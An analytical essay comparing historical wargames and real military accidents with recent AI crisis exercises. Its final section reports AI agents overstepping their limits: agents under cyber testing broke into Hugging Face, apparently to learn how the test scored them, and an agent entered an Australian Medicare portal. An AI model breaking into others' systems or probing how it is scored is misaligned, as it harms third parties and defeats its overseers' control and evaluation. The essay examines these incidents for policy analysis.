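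*Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) reports that the 26 games took place between 1958 and 1972, and that players mentioned deterrence in 12 of them, nuclear weapons' lack of practical use in nine and reputation in eight. Ethics came up in only three. In one game, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

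This restraint matches the real record, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the match is only meaningful if the scenarios tempted players to use nuclear weapons, and Ludvik complains that Pauly's article and its appendix give little detail about most of the scenarios. One game, for example, concerned a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, nobody would have expected the players to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik also considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable.

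He trusts another of Pauly's findings, that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Exercises that rely on students or junior analysts may therefore make nuclear use look more likely than it is.

Even if officials and the public make different choices, they may react similarly to a change in circumstances. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded in 2022 that political scientists overstate the gap between the two groups. Suppose that 20 per cent of officials and 50 per cent of students would order a strike, and that a threatening speech by the rival raises each figure by 15 points. An experiment with students would then measure the effect of the speech correctly but greatly overestimate how many officials would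 order the strike.

Players' behavior depends on the kind of game as well as the kind of player. In games at RAND in the 1950s, mathematicians used nuclear weapons quickly, while social scientists held back. J. R. Emery, in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), links the difference to the realism of the social scientists' games and the emotions they aroused. Many of the people at RAND had also fled or lived through the Second World War. Few of today's players have comparable memories, so they may not show the same restraint.

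### The games that forecast Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967, senior American officials played the Sigma games, a classified series about the growing war in Vietnam. Players included National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that games with different scenarios, rules and players repeatedly led to the conclusion that bombing would not make North Vietnam give in and that the United States would find itself in a long and costly war. One reason, suggested by a game in April 1964, was that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south, needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day, so air attacks on their supply routes would have little effect.

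The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) relays the account of Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who ran a 1964 study that included one of these games or something very similar. General Earle Wheeler, who led the team playing North Vietnam, refused to give in to American pressure and sent more troops into the south. The American team kept bombing as South Vietnam's position got worse.

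Both sides behaved in the game much as the real governments did over the next few years. Wheeler, an American general, correctly guessed how Hanoi would respond. Americans who play Chinese leaders in AI exercises may sometimes guess correctly too, but one good guess does not show that they usually will.

The American team's choices are less surprising, because the players came from the departments planning the war and so knew which options the government favoured. Playing the enemy does not seem to have changed Wheeler's advice, since he went on to support heavier bombing as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

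The Hoover Institution makes stronger claims for the Sigma games. It says they produced the correct dates for the start of the bombing campaign and the landing of Marines at Da Nang. It also says they indicated that the war could require as many as 500,000 American troops and predicted massive protest at home.

Hindsight makes some of these successes look better than they are. Officials who were already considering a bombing campaign could put a plausible date on it without any insight from a game. The games also produced many details, and people who know how the war went will pick out the ones that came true. The designers of a 1966 game, for example, assumed that famine and military losses would make North Vietnam agree to de-escalate, but nobody cites that as a successful prediction. A fair test would list everything the games implied about the war and count the errors as well as the hits.

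This objection weakens the conclusion about bombing less than it weakens the dates, because several games reached that conclusion and officials took it seriously before they knew how the war would end. Undersecretary of State George Ball cited a game in 1964 when he argued against an air campaign. LeMay, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the games as useless or biased, partly because they thought the designers had underrated air power. It was reasonable at the time to ask whether the rules underrated air power, although the war later suggested that they did not.

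It is unclear whether President Lyndon Johnson knew the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went beyond McNamara, while Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read the results of his study. Robert Johnson also admitted that his committee had no alternative strategy to offer. A leader who believed the warning could still have escalated because every other option looked worse.

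Schneider warned at the Hoover Institution against judging a game by whether it predicted the future. She considers games more useful for understanding the beliefs and reasoning behind decisions. By that standard, the Sigma games would have been worth playing even if bombing had worked.

### Half a billion dead in 1983

Proud Prophet, an American game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union, began in June 1983. Several hundred people played for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the final decisions through stand-ins, because Weinberger thought the other players would behave differently if they knew he was involved. Unlike most players in the AI exercises, both men held the offices they represented.

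Frank Jones describes the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. It opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. When Soviet forces broke through NATO's lines, Weinberger approved the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team replied in kind. Both teams used a hotline to explain that their attacks were limited, but neither believed the other. The strikes grew until Weinberger ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and the game ended with half a billion people dead.

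Players in several AI exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing, but Proud Prophet is a warning that such a channel may not help much. Its players had one and used it, but telling the other side that a nuclear strike was limited did little when that side could see the strikes getting bigger.

The official report is heavily redacted, and Jones relies mainly on later accounts by Paul Bracken, who observed the game, and Phillip Karber, who helped create it. According to Bracken, the game persuaded Weinberger and Vessey to throw out several strategies, including the early use of nuclear weapons. This may be true, but both witnesses were close to the game and had reason to remember it as important.

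One of the lessons is also doubtful. The Soviet team answered limited strikes with massive retaliation instead of accepting a ceasefire. Jones takes this as a sign that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But Americans played the Soviet team too, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game showed what those experts expected Moscow to do, and their expectations were never tested in a war.

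Pauly's players mostly avoided nuclear weapons, while Weinberger, in Proud Prophet, used them and kept using more. The scenario probably explains much of the difference. NATO's defences were collapsing, the situation for which it had planned nuclear strikes, and players followed the plans. Weinberger was also standing in for a president, and even a real defence secretary can't be sure what he would order if the final decision were his.

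The real superpowers survived two scares in the months after the game. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. In November, Soviet forces went on unusual alert during NATO's Able Archer exercise. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes an official American review which found that the officers in charge reduced the danger "by doing nothing", meaning that they did not raise the alert level of their own forces in response.

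Their restraint supports League and Dawson's view, in War on the Rocks, that the bias towards action in games "runs contrary to reality".

### What governments did after real accidents

Some real accidents and false alarms between nuclear-armed rivals resemble the AI scenarios more closely than Able Archer does. A recorded exercise set off the fastest of these, the false missile alarm of November 1979. The United States recalled its aircraft, and according to Eurasia Review no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. Nobody had died, so the two governments could argue about it afterwards. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain about the danger of such errors.

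The loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 on 1 September 1983 was far worse. The airliner strayed into Soviet airspace and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, including a member of the US Congress. Moscow first said an intruding plane had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. The same day, the United States used intercepted radio traffic to accuse the Soviet Union of shooting the airliner down. President Ronald Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity. The Soviet government admitted on 6 September that its fighter had brought the plane down, but insisted the flight was a spy mission.

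American intelligence analysts soon judged that Soviet commanders had probably mistaken the airliner for a reconnaissance plane. This did little to soften the public accusations. But Reagan responded mainly by restricting the Soviet airline Aeroflot, demanding compensation and suspending some talks. He kept the nuclear arms negotiations going.

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The United States said within a day that it had made a mistake, and later explained that the CIA had misidentified the building. President Bill Clinton apologised, but China's leader, Jiang Zemin, would not take his call for several days. China demanded an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council, broke off military contacts and suspended talks on arms control, while crowds threw stones at the American embassy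 in Beijing.

In the Belgrade case, Chinese officials said they did not find the explanation convincing. Americans and Chinese who role-played a fatal algorithmic error in the talks that DefenseScoop described expected the same reaction. The Belgrade case also shows, as the account of the role-play does not, that a government can refuse to believe a killing was an accident and still decide not to retaliate with force. Washington later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the embassy. The Hoover game's response form did not include an apology or compensation among the options.

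In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. Each government blamed the other's pilot. American officials struggled at first to reach anyone senior in Beijing. China held the 24 crew members and demanded an apology, while President George W. Bush called for their return. After 11 days, the American ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing, without accepting blame for the collision. China then released the crew.

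That letter took longer to negotiate than any of the AI exercises took to play, so diplomats had time to find words that each government could describe differently at home. A group with two hours to respond to a pilot's death can recommend an apology, but it doesn't have time to find wording that would bring the crew back.

These cases suggest that the Hoover game's "status quo" China is believable, though Beijing was much angrier in 1999. But none of the three fatal accidents happened while the two countries' forces were facing each other over Taiwan. A Chinese government that already feared an American intervention might be less patient than Jiang was.

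### Errors that did lead to force

These accidents are famous partly because the crises ended peacefully. If one had led to war, historians would probably count it among that war's causes rather than include it in a list like this, so the list makes governments look better at surviving accidents than they are.

The American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 men. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and many Americans blamed Spain. The United States and Spain were at war within about ten weeks. The cause remains disputed, but a later navy study concluded that a fire in the ship's own coal had probably set off its ammunition.

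The Gulf of Tonkin incident, midway through the years of the Sigma games, is closer to the AI scenarios because faulty sensor readings helped bring about an American attack before anyone checked them properly. North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer on 2 August 1964. Two days later, American ships reported a second attack, which almost certainly never happened. Their crews had misread radar and sonar signals in bad weather. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress soon gave him broad authority to use force.

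Neither Spain nor North Vietnam had nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war may explain why the later crises ended peacefully, and if so, rivals such as the United States and China have some protection against accidental war. But luck could also explain it. If each of the four cases had carried a one-in-ten chance of war, the chance of all four ending peacefully would still have been about two in three.

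### The first break-ins by AI agents

Real AI agents have now caused incidents like those that exercise designers used to invent. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source and moved to contain them. It is unclear whether anyone suspected a foreign state before then.

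OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. Players in Robot Insurgency would have struggled to guess that motive, and few intelligence officers would have looked for it.

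Identifying the source took about a week from the end of the attack, much like the gap between the two turns in Robot Insurgency. But the agents in RAND's exercise had no owner, while these had one with records of what they had done. That should make attribution easier, provided the owner realises it should look. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If a government had asked the company during that time whether it was responsible, it might have sincerely but wrongly said no.

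Such a mistake would be dangerous between rivals. If Washington unknowingly gave Beijing a false denial and corrected it a week later, Chinese officials might well remember how Moscow changed its story about the Korean airliner and conclude that the Americans had lied too.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also entered an online portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Slow detection, slow disclosure or both could explain the delay of about three months, but a government that already distrusted the United States would probably see it as a cover-up. It is again unclear whether Australian officials ever suspected that a state was responsible.

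The news broke during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Alpert wrote in *US v China*, an opinion article in the Straits Times, that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts with no political decision behind them. The attack on Hugging Face had already raised that prospect two months earlier, though its target was a company rather than a government.

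Neither incident happened during a military crisis between rivals. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, and Australia is an American ally with little reason to suspect Washington of attacking its health insurance system. The incidents show that agents can break into other people's systems without orders from any government, and that the agents' owner may be slow to find out or to tell the victim. They provide no evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if the same agents entered a Chinese military network while American warships were approaching Taiwan.
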